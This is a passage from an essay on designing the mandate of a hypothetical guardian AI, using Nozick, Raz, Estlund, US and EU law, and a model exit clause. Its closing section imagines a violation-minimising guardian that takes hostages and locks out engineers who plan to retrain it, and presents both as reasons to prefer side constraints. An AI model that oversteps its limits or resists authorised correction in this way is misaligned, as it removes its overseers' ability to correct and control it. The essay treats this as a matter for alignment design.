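Even then, the ban would cover only force against people who have not consented to that force. In Nozick's terms, "Voluntary consent opens the border for crossings." If monks have accepted their abbot's discipline and still do, the guardian cannot take over disciplining them on the ground that it would judge more fairly.

### What the guardian owes the communities it disarms

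Most communities that the guardian disarmed would have done nothing wrong. It would take their weapons because they might do harm, and the principle of compensation covers such cases.

Suppose a town has a militia that keeps raiders off the road, arrests violent drunks and, on market days, charges passing merchants a fee for not robbing them. If the guardian takes the militia's rifles, it owes the town protection from raiders. Nozick's agency owed the farmer protection only against its own clients, because they were the only people it had stopped him from acting against. The guardian has to protect the town against everyone, because it forbids the town to use force against anyone. If the militia could reach the road in ten minutes but the guardian takes two hours, the guardian also owes the town something for the difference, such as alarms and a shelter. It owes nothing for the lost fees,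 which Nozick would treat as a protection racket because the merchants would be just as well off if the militia did not exist.

Bargaining power is harder to value. In the case of the dammed river, the guardian's ban on force means the people downstream can no longer threaten the dam. If they had a right to the water, the threat was a way of enforcing it, and the guardian owes them a court that will enforce it instead. If they had no such right, they have lost only an opportunity for extortion. So nobody can calculate what the guardian owes them without first deciding who has a right to the river.

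The rifles also gave the town some protection against the guardian. Sixty militiamen could not have defeated it, but a hundred such towns might have inflicted serious losses on it if it abused them. The guardian cannot replace this protection by offering its own, because it is what the towns need protection from. The nearest substitute may be a share in the power to suspend the guardian.

Nozick's principle also restrains people who impose a ban only if they actually pay the compensation. The clients of a private agency would see the cost of a ban in their bills and might decide it wasn't worth it. A guardian that can disarm a town without paying faces no such check. The mandate should therefore require it to protect the town before collecting the rifles.

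### Whether the guardian may forbid competitors

Nozick says he became interested in anarchism through a long conversation with Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted private firms to replace the state entirely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Rothbard objected to Nozick's account of the state, arguing that if protection were close to a natural monopoly, history should include some states that arose because customers freely signed up, and that it includes none. In a chapter that Mises Daily reprinted as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he concludes that Nozick's account cannot justify any existing state, even one that later shrinks to a minimal size.

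Nobody has built a guardian AI yet, so its founders could still try to do so without violating anyone's rights. But governments would probably fund it through taxes, and for Rothbard that would be enough to condemn it. The same objection applies to every existing police force, so it gives people who accept the police no special reason to reject a guardian.

Rothbard's case against the ban on competitors is more troublesome. He denies that risk alone justifies force. In his view, you may stop someone who is attacking you or is about to, but not someone whose methods merely worry you. Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that Nozick's attempt fails at every step, and traces much of the trouble to Nozick's conception of rights as restricted rather than absolute. If the farmer's right to punish a thief is absolute, compensating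 the farmer does not entitle the agency to override it.

Rothbard also objects to the form of compensation, since the agency gives the independent the product he refused to buy. Nozick could answer that the agency owes him compensation for a disadvantage, however much he dislikes the product. But a sect that considers it sinful to accept help from a machine would not benefit from the guardian's protection. The guardian would have to compensate the sect another way, perhaps by funding human guards.

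The libertarian writer Roy Childs posed the problem as a dilemma in 1969, before Nozick's book appeared. If a citizen leaves a minimal government for a competing protection service that respects everybody's rights, the government must either use force against someone who has attacked nobody or let him go and lose its monopoly. Nozick can answer that the competitor's procedures may be unreliable. Childs (1977), in *The Invisible Hand Strikes Back*, therefore imagines an agency that copies the minimal state's procedures and lets state officials watch its trials, so the state cannot claim that the agency is riskier than itself. If the newcomer charges less, customers move to it and other agencies follow its example, until the state is one firm among several. The state then loses its monopoly through the same kind of invisible-hand process by which Nozick says it arose, without anyone violating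 anyone's rights.

Childs's scenario is a particular problem for a guardian AI because software is easy to copy. A rival that ran an exact copy of the guardian under the same instructions would have the same error rate, so the guardian could not justify forbidding the rival as unreliable. The guardian's defenders would have to argue that the rival might alter its copy, or that two armed systems might fight even if each judged cases well.

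Cofone (2013), in *La mano invisible aplaude de nuevo*, answers Childs by treating security as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A patrol that clears bandits from a road makes it safer for every traveller, so private agencies may provide too few patrols. This is a good reason for everybody to fund a common protector, but a weaker reason to ban private agencies, because a government can supply a public good alongside private providers.

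The danger of war between guardians is a better reason. But this argument rests on consequences. Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do, so he could not accept a ban on rival guardians merely because it would prevent more rights violations than it committed. Drafters who accept the argument can still keep the monopoly narrow, because two services that escort people out of closed communities don't pose the same danger as two guardians with missiles. The mandate could reserve strategic weapons for the guardian and license any escort service that met a published standard.

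### Why a good guardian may not be owed obedience

Even if Nozick could answer all of this, the elders might still ask why they have to obey. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) separates two questions that political philosophers often conflate. Justifying a state means showing that having it is morally acceptable and better than having no state. A state is legitimate with respect to you if it has the right to impose new duties on you and to have you obey them. That right depends on the state's particular relationship with you, so its good qualities are not enough to establish it. Similarly, a firm that mows lawns honestly and well does not gain the right to mow yours and bill you.

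Even if the firm wronged nobody in acquiring every mower in town, that does not give it this right either. In *Consent Theory for Libertarians* (2005), Simmons argues that Nozick and other libertarians neglected the problem of political obligation, and that they should accept that a state acquires authority over people only if they actually consent to it.

Nozick could concede much of this. In his view, any legitimacy a state has in coercing people without their consent comes from moral prohibitions that it is permissible to enforce. When the guardian orders the elders to unlock the storeroom, it enforces a duty they had before anyone built the guardian, so the order can be proper even if they owe the guardian no obedience. An order to register every resident by the first of March is different, because nobody had that duty until the guardian announced it. However useful the register or admirable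 the guardian, on Simmons's account a community that never consented has no duty to obey. A clause saying that communities "shall comply with the guardian's instructions" does not distinguish between these orders. Drafters could instead separate the powers that enforce existing duties from those that create new ones, and seek consent for the latter.

### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought authority could be legitimate without consent. Raz (2006), in *The Problem of Authority*, addresses how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. In his service conception, authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. An authority is legitimate over you if it meets two conditions:

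- Normal justification: you would comply better with the reasons that already apply to you by following the authority's directives than by relying on your own judgement.
- Independence: the matter is one where complying with those reasons is more important than deciding for yourself.

If both hold, the directive pre-empts your own assessment, so you set your view aside rather than treat the directive as one more consideration. Suppose two towns each control a floodgate on the same river. Each town's engineer sees one gauge, while the guardian sees them all. An engineer who follows the guardian's orders only when she agrees with them will flood the other town more often, so she should follow them even when her own estimate differs.

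*The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) points out that authority is always over particular people and within a particular scope. This suits a pluralist framework, because the guardian could have authority over floodgates but not over prayer. The independence condition plausibly excludes from its authority many decisions that communities exist to make, such as whom to marry and how to worship.

The elders are a harder case because they believe Ruth will lose her soul if she leaves, and so see every reason to keep her. If authority depends on the reasons people think they have, the guardian has no authority over the elders when Ruth most needs it. If authority depends on the reasons people really have, somebody must decide what those are, and a guardian that did so would be certifying its own authority. A harm floor that nearly every community accepts would reduce this problem, though not for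 a community that rejects it.

People also need some way to tell that a guide is reliable. If checking the guardian's advice is as hard for the towns as predicting the flood themselves, they gain nothing from a policy of following it. And a guardian could meet both of Raz's conditions without giving anybody a say. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that normal justification doesn't explain what makes a democratic authority legitimate. A citizen who loses a vote on a tax may have reason to accept the result because her vote counted equally, even though an expert would have chosen a better tax.

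### The country that never signed

A treaty of the kind Neyman proposes avoids some of these problems, because it can create new duties for those who consent to it. But suppose two great powers agree on a guardian and a third country never signs. This third country has twelve million people, a small army and a good AI laboratory, and it has never attacked anyone.

The treaty alone gives the guardian no authority in the third country. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties codifies the rule that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Whatever the guardian does there therefore needs some other justification.

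The guardian may use force against a non-signatory country if that country's army marches on a signatory, because the signatory may defend itself and may ask the guardian to help. On Nozick's view, the guardian may also help a minority inside the country that calls for rescue from a massacre. International law is much less permissive about this kind of intervention, so drafters who rely on Nozick here should expect governments to object.

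Closing the AI laboratory is harder to justify. The laboratory might produce a dangerous rival to the guardian, but it has not harmed anybody, so the signatories would be forbidding an activity only because it is risky, and would owe the third country compensation for any disadvantage. Although nobody else may build a rival either, the third country would still be worse placed than the great powers, which chose the guardian's duties and can amend them. To put it in a comparable position, the signatories would have to offer it some control over the guardian as well as a share of the benefits.

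Orders to install sensors throughout the country or help pay for the guardian would create new duties, and the treaty does not oblige a non-signatory to accept them. As one alternative, Neyman imagines a Chinese guardian that oversees the United States and its allies while an American guardian oversees the rest of the world. This would make the problem worse, because it would put the third country under the guardian of a power with which it had no agreement.

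If a country does not sign at first, the great powers could press it to do so later. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state's consent was obtained through an unlawful threat or use of force. The guardian might never make an explicit threat, but a signature means little if the country knows it will be treated as a signatory either way. To make refusal a real option, the mandate would have to list the few things the guardian may do in countries that refuse, and forbid everything else.

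Even if a government signs the treaty freely, most people in the country will never have been asked. Ruth's elders might truthfully say that no one in their community agreed to anything. If Simmons is right that legitimacy requires each person's actual consent, a treaty between governments falls well short of that requirement.

### Knowing better is not enough

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund describes the expert/boss fallacy, which is to infer that people should rule because they know best what to do. "You might be correct," he writes, "but what makes you boss?" His objection applies to any guardian whose claim to rule rests on superior judgement.

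*Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the argument Estlund rejects: political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule, so the elite should rule. Estlund attacks the third premise and does not rely on denying the others. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), he grants that there can be legitimate bosses, but he thinks expertise justifies authority only if the claim to expertise is generally acceptable. It need not be acceptable to everybody, however crazy they are. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

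Caplan's first reply counts somewhat against majority rule, but it does not explain why knowledge would confer authority. Raz connects the two by tying authority to how well it helps people follow their own reasons. Estlund's point still applies if reasonable people dispute whether the guardian helps them. They might all accept its flood forecasts after seeing it predict a hundred floods, but they are much less likely to agree that it knows how much family loyalty should count against a member's freedom. Estlund's point also applies to Nozick's account if the guardian treats its reliability as a general right to rule, and to a treaty if its signatories claim to bind the third country because they understand the danger better.

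*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* discusses a reply from the philosopher Jason Brennan. He argues that incompetence can disqualify people from holding power over others, even if expertise entitles no one to hold it. Nozick's ban on the farmer works the same way, because the agency stops him for relying on tea leaves without claiming to be wise itself. A guardian could use this argument against a community court that regularly punishes innocent outsiders.

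But disqualifying one enforcer does not authorize another to replace it. If the court is too unreliable to punish outsiders, it must stop punishing them. The guardian does not take over the court's other work, such as registering marriages and dividing estates, unless the people concerned give it that work. It also gains no right to put sensors in the third country, however badly that country's courts perform.

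## Listing the guardian's powers and the rules that limit them

If being good at the job gives the guardian no general right to rule, its mandate must specify what it may do. This is usually done with a closed list of "enumerated powers". The enforcer holds only the powers on the list, and the communities keep the rest. The founders of the United States and the European Union both used this method, and both governments now do many things that their lists don't obviously cover.

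### How Archipelago's list grew

Scott Alexander's Archipelago, the scheme whose capital city would take Ruth in, shows how quickly a guardian's list of powers can grow even when nobody in the story wants power. In his post on Slate Star Codex, a wizard gives any large enough group of like-minded people a ship and directions to an empty archipelago. The wizard bans war between the communities they found and sets up a united government, UniGov, to enforce the ban. Every community contributes to an army whose only job is to stop invasions. In the next paragraph, Alexander gives the army a second job, making communities stop emitting carbon if global warming threatens the others.

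UniGov also stops communities from sending media, or goods such as televisions, to places that don't want them. It guarantees free exit, sets laws on raising children, requires a class and taxes some of the people who leave. Later in the essay, when Alexander discusses communities that separate by race, he adds taxes that move money from richer communities to poorer ones.

Few of these powers have much to do with leaving a community:

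| UniGov's power | Does the exit right need it? |
|---|---|
| Stop invasions | Indirectly, because a conqueror could close the borders. Its main purpose is peace. |
| Limit carbon emissions | No. |
| Keep out unwanted media and goods | No. A community could use it to hide the alternatives from its members. |
| Run embassies and fly people out for free | Yes. |
| Punish communities that coerce people who want to leave | Yes, in some form. |
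| Keep a capital city open to everyone | Yes, or some people would have nowhere to go. |
| Teach every child about the other communities | Yes, as far as the class covers where else they could live and how to get there. |
| Regulate how parents raise children | Mostly no. These laws chiefly enforce a harm floor. |
| Tax people who leave a high-tax community after benefiting from it | No. It makes leaving more expensive. |
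| Redistribute money between communities | No. |

Two of the powers work against the right to exit. The media rule lets each community decide how much contact it has with the outside, so Ruth's elders could use it to keep out leaflets about how to leave. The tax is meant for people who benefit from a community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. Alexander sees that a woman who fled an oppressive community shouldn't have to fund it, so he suggests that she might pay UniGov instead, but UniGov would then collect money from people whose right to leave it guarantees.

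Even the powers UniGov needs to protect people's ability to leave can be too broad. Its class for children also teaches a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world", which lets UniGov decide what counts as brainwashing. And if a community uses the slightest coercion to keep someone, UniGov "burns their city and salts their field". Alexander is presumably exaggerating, but nothing on his list rules this out, and burning the city would also harm other residents who wanted to leave.

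Alexander says that UniGov "does very very little", and the blogger unifixion describes it as doing even less. In *Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, unifixion gives UniGov the single task of protecting the right to leave, and argues that the more urgently people need a central body, the narrower its mandate should be. Unifixion thinks that if activists used the International Atomic Energy Agency to promote gay rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran would end up with nuclear weapons. The same reasoning applies to a guardian. A strict sect might tolerate an embassy that only handles departures, but would have good reason to shut out one that also inspected its schools.

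Keeping the peace and limiting pollution may still justify an enforcer. But drafters should put them in separate articles, each with its own purpose and permitted means, so that an army raised to stop invasions is not sent to Ruth's gate.

### Powers that nobody wrote down

Even a list that covered only exit would leave room for implied powers, which are unlisted powers that the enforcer claims are necessary for using the listed ones. The classic case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress had set up a national bank, and Maryland taxed the notes of banks that the state had not chartered. James McCulloch, the cashier of the national bank's Baltimore branch, issued notes without paying the tax. The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, borrow, regulate commerce and wage war, but does not mention banks. Maryland argued that Congress therefore had no power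 to create one.

Chief Justice John Marshall disagreed. He wrote that a constitution listing every means of using every power would be as long as a legal code, and that the public would probably never understand it. The Constitution also lets Congress make laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its powers. Maryland read "necessary" as "indispensable". Marshall thought the word often meant merely useful or convenient, and pointed out that the drafters had written "absolutely necessary" in another clause when they wanted something stricter. Under his test, a law is constitutional if its end is legitimate and within the scope of the Constitution, and its means are appropriate, plainly adapted to that end and not prohibited. The Court ruled that the bank met this test and that Maryland could not tax it.

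Marshall said the Court would strike down a law that used a listed power as a pretext for pursuing some other object. He also thought that some powers, such as making war and levying taxes, are too important to infer from other powers. But he left Congress to judge how necessary a measure is, and in this case the doctrine restrained only Maryland.

Marshall's own example shows how one inference leads to another. The Constitution lets Congress establish post offices and post roads. People inferred from this a power to carry the mail, and from that a power to punish anyone who robs it. A post office would work badly without these powers. But suppose the guardian's mandate lets it "help people leave". It can't help them without knowing who they are, so it infers a power to interview every resident once a year. The interviews require a register of residents, and the register will be inaccurate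 unless the guardian can punish parents who don't report births. Each step is about as reasonable as Marshall's, but together they put every community under permanent supervision.

Deference to Congress also made more sense than deference to a guardian would, because voters can remove members of Congress at elections but can't remove the guardian. In a later case, *Gibbons v. Ogden* (1824), Marshall described voters' influence at elections as the only restraint on Congress's power over commerce.

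Drafters can avoid much of this by writing a mandate that excludes implied powers and lists the permitted means. Marshall noted that the earlier Articles of Confederation had excluded implied powers, but the Constitution he was interpreting did not mention them and was not presented as a list of means. He worried that such a list would be too long. That is a serious concern for a constitution that must provide for a nation's finances and defense, but the ways of getting one person through a gate fit on a page. He also worried that drafters cannot foresee every crisis, and that problem does apply here. A guardian that lacks a means it turns out to need will have to wait for an amendment while somebody stays locked in.

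### Home-grown wheat and marijuana

A list can also be stretched by reading one of its words broadly. The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "among the several States". In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court held that this power covered wheat a farmer grew for his own use. Roscoe Filburn fed some of his wheat to his animals, ground some into flour and kept some for seed. The government had allotted him 11.1 acres of wheat for 1941, and it fined him $117.11 after he sowed 23.

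Filburn's wheat made no noticeable difference to the national price. But the Court reasoned that a farmer who grows his own wheat doesn't buy any, and that if many farmers did the same, the price would fall. It held that Filburn was subject to federal regulation even though his own contribution was "trivial by itself." Lawyers call this aggregation, because it judges one person's conduct by the combined effect of everyone like him.

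Sixty years later, the same reasoning was applied to a few marijuana plants. California allowed seriously ill people to use marijuana on a doctor's advice, but federal law did not. When federal drug agents came for Diane Monson's homegrown plants, local officers tried to protect her. According to SCOTUSblog, the local officers gave in after a three-hour standoff, and Monson read California's law aloud while the agents cut down her plants.

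In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with the federal government. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Court did not have to decide whether home-grown marijuana actually affected the national market, only whether Congress had a "rational basis" for thinking so. The Court also held that judges could not exempt Monson because her case was trivial, since they may not pick individual instances out of a class that Congress can regulate. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, writing that if Congress could regulate marijuana that had never been sold or crossed a state line, it could regulate "virtually anything".

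It would be very dangerous to let a guardian use aggregation, that is, to regulate an act because of its combined effect when many people do it. Suppose a mother tells her son at bedtime that people outside the valley are wicked. One story changes little, but if every mother in the valley tells it, fewer children will grow up wanting to leave. A guardian with power over "practices that impede exit" could therefore regulate bedtime stories. It could easily supply a rational basis for doing so, probably with better statistics than Congress has had. The mandate should allow it to act only on what somebody has done to a particular person.

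### Limits that came back

The U.S. Supreme Court eventually set a limit on the commerce power in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), when it struck down a federal law against carrying a gun near a school. The government's lawyers had argued that guns harm education and that worse education harms the economy. The majority refused to "pile inference upon inference" in a way that would turn the commerce power into a general police power. Kenneth Thomas notes in *The Power to Regulate Commerce* (2014), a report for members of Congress, that this was the first time since 1937 that the Court had struck down a federal law purely for exceeding the commerce power.

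Five years later, in *United States v. Morrison*, the Court struck down a law that let victims of gender-motivated violence sue their attackers in federal court. Congress had collected extensive findings about how such violence affects the economy. The Court said that findings can help, but judges decide whether the effect is one the Constitution lets Congress regulate. This precedent is useful for a mandate because the guardian will always be able to produce findings to justify its actions.

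But Congress soon re-enacted the gun law, adding a requirement that the gun had moved in interstate commerce or otherwise affected it. Lower courts have upheld the new version many times, according to Constitutional Law Reporter. Since most guns have crossed a state line at some point, the requirement excludes very few cases.

Something similar happened with a law that required most Americans to have health insurance. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a power to regulate commerce presupposes some commerce to regulate, so Congress could not use it to make people buy something. Otherwise, in his view, Congress could make them buy anything. Four dissenting justices reached similar conclusions about commerce, but the Court upheld the requirement under another listed power, the power to tax.

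Kenneth Thomas judged that *Lopez* and *Morrison* had a fairly modest effect. He counted more than 700 provisions of federal law that refer to interstate or foreign commerce, on subjects including professional boxing, endangered species and child support. The limits stopped some laws, but a determined Congress could often reach the same result by rewording a law or relying on another power. A mandate therefore needs triggers that are hard to satisfy by rewording, and a rule that bars the guardian from using one article to do what another forbids.

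### What the European Union asks first

The European Union's treaties approach the problem differently. They contain three principles that apply before the Union acts:

- Conferral: have the member states given the Union this power? If not, it remains with them.
- Subsidiarity: where the Union shares a power with its members, are they unable to achieve the aim sufficiently themselves, and could the Union achieve it better because of its scale or effects?
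- Proportionality: does the measure go no further than its aim requires?

The EU's Court of Justice applies all three and has used conferral to strike down some laws. In 2000, the court annulled a directive that banned nearly all tobacco advertising. The Union had relied on its power to improve the single market, but the court found that banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols in cafés would not help trade between countries. As in the United States, the legislators then passed a narrower version, which the court upheld.

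National parliaments can also object to a draft EU law on subsidiarity grounds. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) explains that they have eight weeks to do so. If the objections carry at least a third of the parliaments' votes, they trigger a "yellow card", and the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, must review its proposal but may keep it unchanged.

Parliaments reached the threshold for the first time in 2012. The Commission had proposed a regulation, known as Monti II, on how the right to strike relates to companies' freedom to provide services across borders. After twelve parliaments objected, the Commission withdrew the proposal, but it said the reason was a lack of support among member governments and did not concede that it had breached subsidiarity. Rost also cites research by Federico Fabbrini and Katarzyna Granat, who found that many of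 the parliaments had really objected to the policy itself. Parliaments triggered two more yellow cards, in 2013 over a European public prosecutor and in 2016 over workers posted abroad, and the Commission kept both proposals.

The yellow card gives communities an easy way to object together before a proposal takes effect. A guardian's mandate could use the same procedure for proposals to add a power, but make the objection binding.

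### An enforcer that does everything better

Subsidiarity may not limit the guardian, even though it seems to suit a pluralist framework by keeping decisions close to the people they affect. It usually compares how well each level would do a job, and the guardian may win every comparison. Suppose a village's mediator settles seven quarrels in ten and the guardian could settle nine. If the guardian would also do better than the midwife, the schoolteacher and the committee that allots grazing land, the test would give it all of their jobs and leave the village nothing to govern.

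Rost argues that subsidiarity requires someone to show that the lower level cannot cope, and that any authority much more capable than the people under it can show this about almost anything. The communities may even hand over their tasks willingly, through a series of votes that are each sensible. Or the guardian may correctly point out that grazing affects the river, that the river affects the next village, and that it ought to coordinate all three.

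Rost finds a principled answer in the other half of subsidiarity, the idea that governing yourselves has value even when somebody else would do it better. The villagers may prefer a mediator who settles seven quarrels in ten to a guardian that settles nine, because she is one of them and they can argue with her. Showing them the guardian's record would not prove this preference wrong. But somebody still has to enforce it, and Rost suggests boundaries precise enough for an independent reviewer to apply.

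The EU's test helps somewhat here because it requires both that the members cannot sufficiently achieve the aim and that the Union could do it better. "Sufficiently" can refer to a fixed standard, as it does for human courts. If seven in ten meets that standard, it is irrelevant that the guardian achieves nine in ten.

### The German court and the bond purchases

Proportionality can also be hard to judge when a measure has effects outside the mandate it was taken under. The EU treaties put the European Central Bank (ECB) in charge of monetary policy and leave economic policy mostly to the member states. In 2015 the ECB began a programme of buying government bonds that eventually passed two trillion euros. The purchases were meant to raise inflation towards the bank's target, but they also made government borrowing cheaper and affected savers and house prices. The Court of Justice upheld the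 programme in 2018.

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow that judgment, which it called incomprehensible. It ruled that the ECB had exceeded its powers by acting without showing that it had weighed its aim against the economic side effects, and that the Court of Justice had exceeded its own powers by accepting this. Unless the ECB supplied the missing assessment within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part.

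The ECB supplied documents, the German government and parliament declared themselves satisfied, and the purchases continued. The ruling forced a very independent institution to explain itself and left two courts in disagreement over which had final authority.

A duty to give reasons restrains people somewhat, because writing reasons is tiring and writing bad ones is embarrassing. It would restrain a guardian less, because a guardian could write a thorough and persuasive assessment of anything in seconds. A mandate should therefore require facts that others can check. For example, before breaking down a gate, the guardian might have to show when it knocked and what answer it got.

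### What international bodies may infer

The written list of an international organisation's powers can also be incomplete. In 1948, members of a militant group murdered Count Folke Bernadotte, a United Nations mediator, in Jerusalem. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from the government responsible, which the UN Charter doesn't cover. In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice advised that it could. The court reasoned that the UN has the powers essential to its duties, and that its agents could not do dangerous work unless they could rely on it to protect them.

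The court also thought that the UN could bring a claim against a non-member state, which Israel was at the time. The judges held that the founding states, as the vast majority of the international community, could create a body whose legal existence even non-members had to recognise. This reasoning is relevant to drafters who worry about countries that never sign.

Judge Green Hackworth dissented in part. He thought that implied powers must come from powers the members expressly granted, and that the majority was deriving them from the organisation's general purposes. Under his rule, a guardian expressly empowered to open locked doors could use a crowbar, but a guardian whose powers were implied from the general purpose of protecting freedom of exit might be allowed to do almost anything.

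The court was stricter in 1996, when it declined by eleven votes to three to answer a question from the World Health Organization (WHO). The WHO had asked whether a state's use of nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, given the effects on health and the environment. Under the principle of speciality, an international organisation's powers extend only as far as the purposes for which states created it. The WHO may study what nuclear weapons do to people and prepare doctors to treat the victims, but neither task depends on whether using the weapons is legal.

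The doctrine did block a question here, and the court could enforce it simply by not answering. It helped that the General Assembly, whose remit is much wider, had asked a similar question, which the court answered the same day. It is easier to hold a body to its purpose when other bodies can handle what falls outside it. If the guardian is the only institution strong enough to deal with a problem, people will keep asking it to step outside its mandate, and some of them will have good reasons.

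### A model clause for the exit right

The clause below tries to put these lessons into practice for a single power. The periods in it are only illustrations.

1. Trigger. The guardian may act when a resident of a community tells it that she wants to leave and that somebody is stopping her. If anyone else makes the report, the guardian may only ask to speak to her alone. If the community refuses for forty-eight hours, the adjudicator may authorise one visit to hold that conversation.
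2. Evidence. Before it enters to take her out, the guardian must have her own recorded request, no more than fourteen days old, and some evidence besides her word that somebody is confining her or withholding her papers. The adjudicator must agree that this evidence is sufficient.
3. Permitted means. The guardian must first ask the community to release her and return her papers. If that fails, it may issue new papers and send transport. If she still cannot get out, it may enter the building she is in, open locks and restrain anyone who physically blocks the way. It may then take her to a community that has agreed to admit her.
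4. Forbidden means. The guardian may not use lethal force, punish the community, search for anything except her, leave sensors behind, or use what it learns for any other purpose. It may not urge her to leave or to stay. It may not remove anyone who has not asked to go.
5. Time limit. The guardian's authority ends when she reaches her new home, when she withdraws her request in private, or thirty days after she made it. The adjudicator may renew it once, on new evidence.
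6. No other powers. The guardian has no power under this article beyond those listed, even if another would make these more effective. It may not justify an action by adding up the effects of many people's conduct, and it may not use another article to do what this one forbids.

The trigger is narrow because a request from a particular woman is much harder to fabricate than a link to interstate commerce. The third item keeps the response proportionate by fixing the order of the steps, so nobody has to assess a written argument about proportionality afterwards. The ban on lethal force would be hard to impose on human police, who may have to defend their own lives, but a guardian can accept the loss of a robot. If the elders threaten to kill Ruth, the article on the harm floor applies, and drafters would have to write that article with the same care.

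Suppose Ruth gets a message out, the elders ignore the guardian's requests, a neighbour confirms that they have locked her in, and the adjudicator approves the entry. The guardian takes her out safely. But her children, who are six and nine, are asleep in the dormitory and have not asked to leave, so the clause forbids the guardian to take them. The elders will learn from this that they don't need to lock a mother in if they keep her children.

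A better remedy than letting a parent's request cover her children is to give the adjudicator a new power. The adjudicator could order the community to bring the children to a hearing on neutral ground within seven days, and the guardian could enforce only that order. If the parent's request were enough, and the children's father lived in the community and wanted them to stay, the guardian would be settling a custody dispute by removing them. The new power makes the list longer, but the communities can read it and object before they sign, which they couldn't do if the guardian inferred it on the spot.

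The other hard case concerns Daniel, who is twenty-six and has never left the valley where he was born. His sister, who left years ago, reports that the community is holding him against his will. When the guardian speaks to him alone, he says he is happy. He also does not know that there is anywhere else to live. From what it knows about thousands of similar people, the guardian estimates a 95 percent chance that he would choose to leave if he spent a week in the capital.

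A compulsory week in the capital might well count as an appropriate means of protecting exit under Marshall's test, but the clause requires the guardian to withdraw, because Daniel has not asked to leave and the guardian may not urge him to. If the guardian's estimate is right, nineteen out of twenty people like Daniel will stay in a place they would have left if they had known more.

Drafters who find that drawback too serious could add a version of Archipelago's class. It would need its own article, which would limit the lesson to the names of other communities, what life is like in them and how to ask for help, and would assign the teaching to someone other than the guardian. Daniel would then have heard about the capital long before his sister made her report. If he had taken the class and still said he was happy, the guardian would have to leave him where he was, whatever it predicted.

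## Turning the written mandate into an AI's instructions

Suppose the communities sign the exit clause and engineers have to train an AI guardian to carry it out. The quickest method would be to train it on a score. Since the framework exists to protect people like Ruth, the engineers might count how often anybody violates it and train the guardian to keep that number as low as possible. But this score would ignore how the guardian lowers the number, so the training would leave out the clause's list of permitted means.

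Compare two instructions:

- Minimise violations of the framework.
- When somebody reports a violation, respond by the listed means and no others.

The two instructions lead to the same behaviour in easy cases. If a polite request is enough to get Ruth's papers out of the safe, a guardian under either instruction makes the request. They differ when the guardian could prevent many violations by committing a few of its own.

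### Nozick's utilitarianism of rights

Nozick described this difference in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Under a "utilitarianism of rights", the goal is to minimise rights violations, so you may violate one person's rights to stop others from violating more. Nozick instead treats rights as side constraints, which limit what you may do yourself, even to prevent others from doing worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a killer who is about to murder three people, and whom you can stop only by killing an innocent fourth person. If your aim is to minimise murders, you should kill the fourth person, but Nozick's view forbids it.

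Suppose the guardian predicts that communities will wrongfully lock up 1,001 of their members next year. It can prevent all of these confinements by taking 1,000 of the elders' grown children hostage. The hostages have done nothing wrong, so the guardian would be committing 1,000 wrongful confinements. But 1,000 is less than 1,001, so a minimising guardian takes the hostages. A guardian under a side constraint takes none and keeps answering calls for help, even if more people are locked up as a result.

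The minimising guardian justifies 1,000 certain confinements by predicting that they will prevent 1,001 others. If the true number is 990, it has increased the violations it was trying to reduce. Nobody could show this afterwards, because the confinements it claims to have prevented never happened. To check whether a guardian kept to a side constraint, the adjudicator only has to find out what the guardian did. For someone drafting a mandate, this may be a better reason to prefer side constraints than the one Nozick gives.

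Nozick's reason is that people lead separate lives. You might accept a painful operation now to avoid worse pain later, because you are the one who benefits. A hostage who loses a year so that a stranger doesn't lose one gets nothing in return. Critics find it odd to care so much about a right without caring much how often people violate it. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick moves from "to some extent" to "entirely". For example, the separateness of persons might count heavily against taking hostages but could still permit it if it saved enough people. Nozick left open whether side constraints hold when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic moral horror".

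One compromise is to count each of the guardian's own violations as ten, so that it would have to prevent more than 10,000 confinements to justify 1,000 of its own. But the guardian would still make the forecasts, and one that watched the whole world could probably find a danger that large. It seems safer to make the constraint absolute in ordinary cases and deal with catastrophes in a separate emergency clause.

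A side constraint also applies over time. *Nozick on Rights* (2019), a set of lecture slides from the University of Virginia, points out that you may not break one now even to stop yourself from breaking it many times later. Suppose the guardian learns that its engineers plan to retrain it, and it expects the retraining to make it cruel. A minimising guardian would have a reason to lock them out. A guardian under a side constraint against resisting authorised correction could warn the adjudicator, but would have to submit if the adjudicator let the retraining go ahead. This could end badly, so it matters a great deal who can authorise a change.

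Constraints alone would not help Ruth, because a guardian could satisfy all of them by never leaving its depot. The mandate also needs a duty to respond, which should apply to each request, since a duty to keep total violations down would bring back the minimising goal. If two people call at once and the guardian has one vehicle, it needs a rule for deciding whom to help first, but it doesn't need a target for total violations.

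### How a minimising guardian would gain from power

Hostage-taking would at least be easy to recognise as wrong. Much of what a minimising guardian had reason to do would look like diligence.

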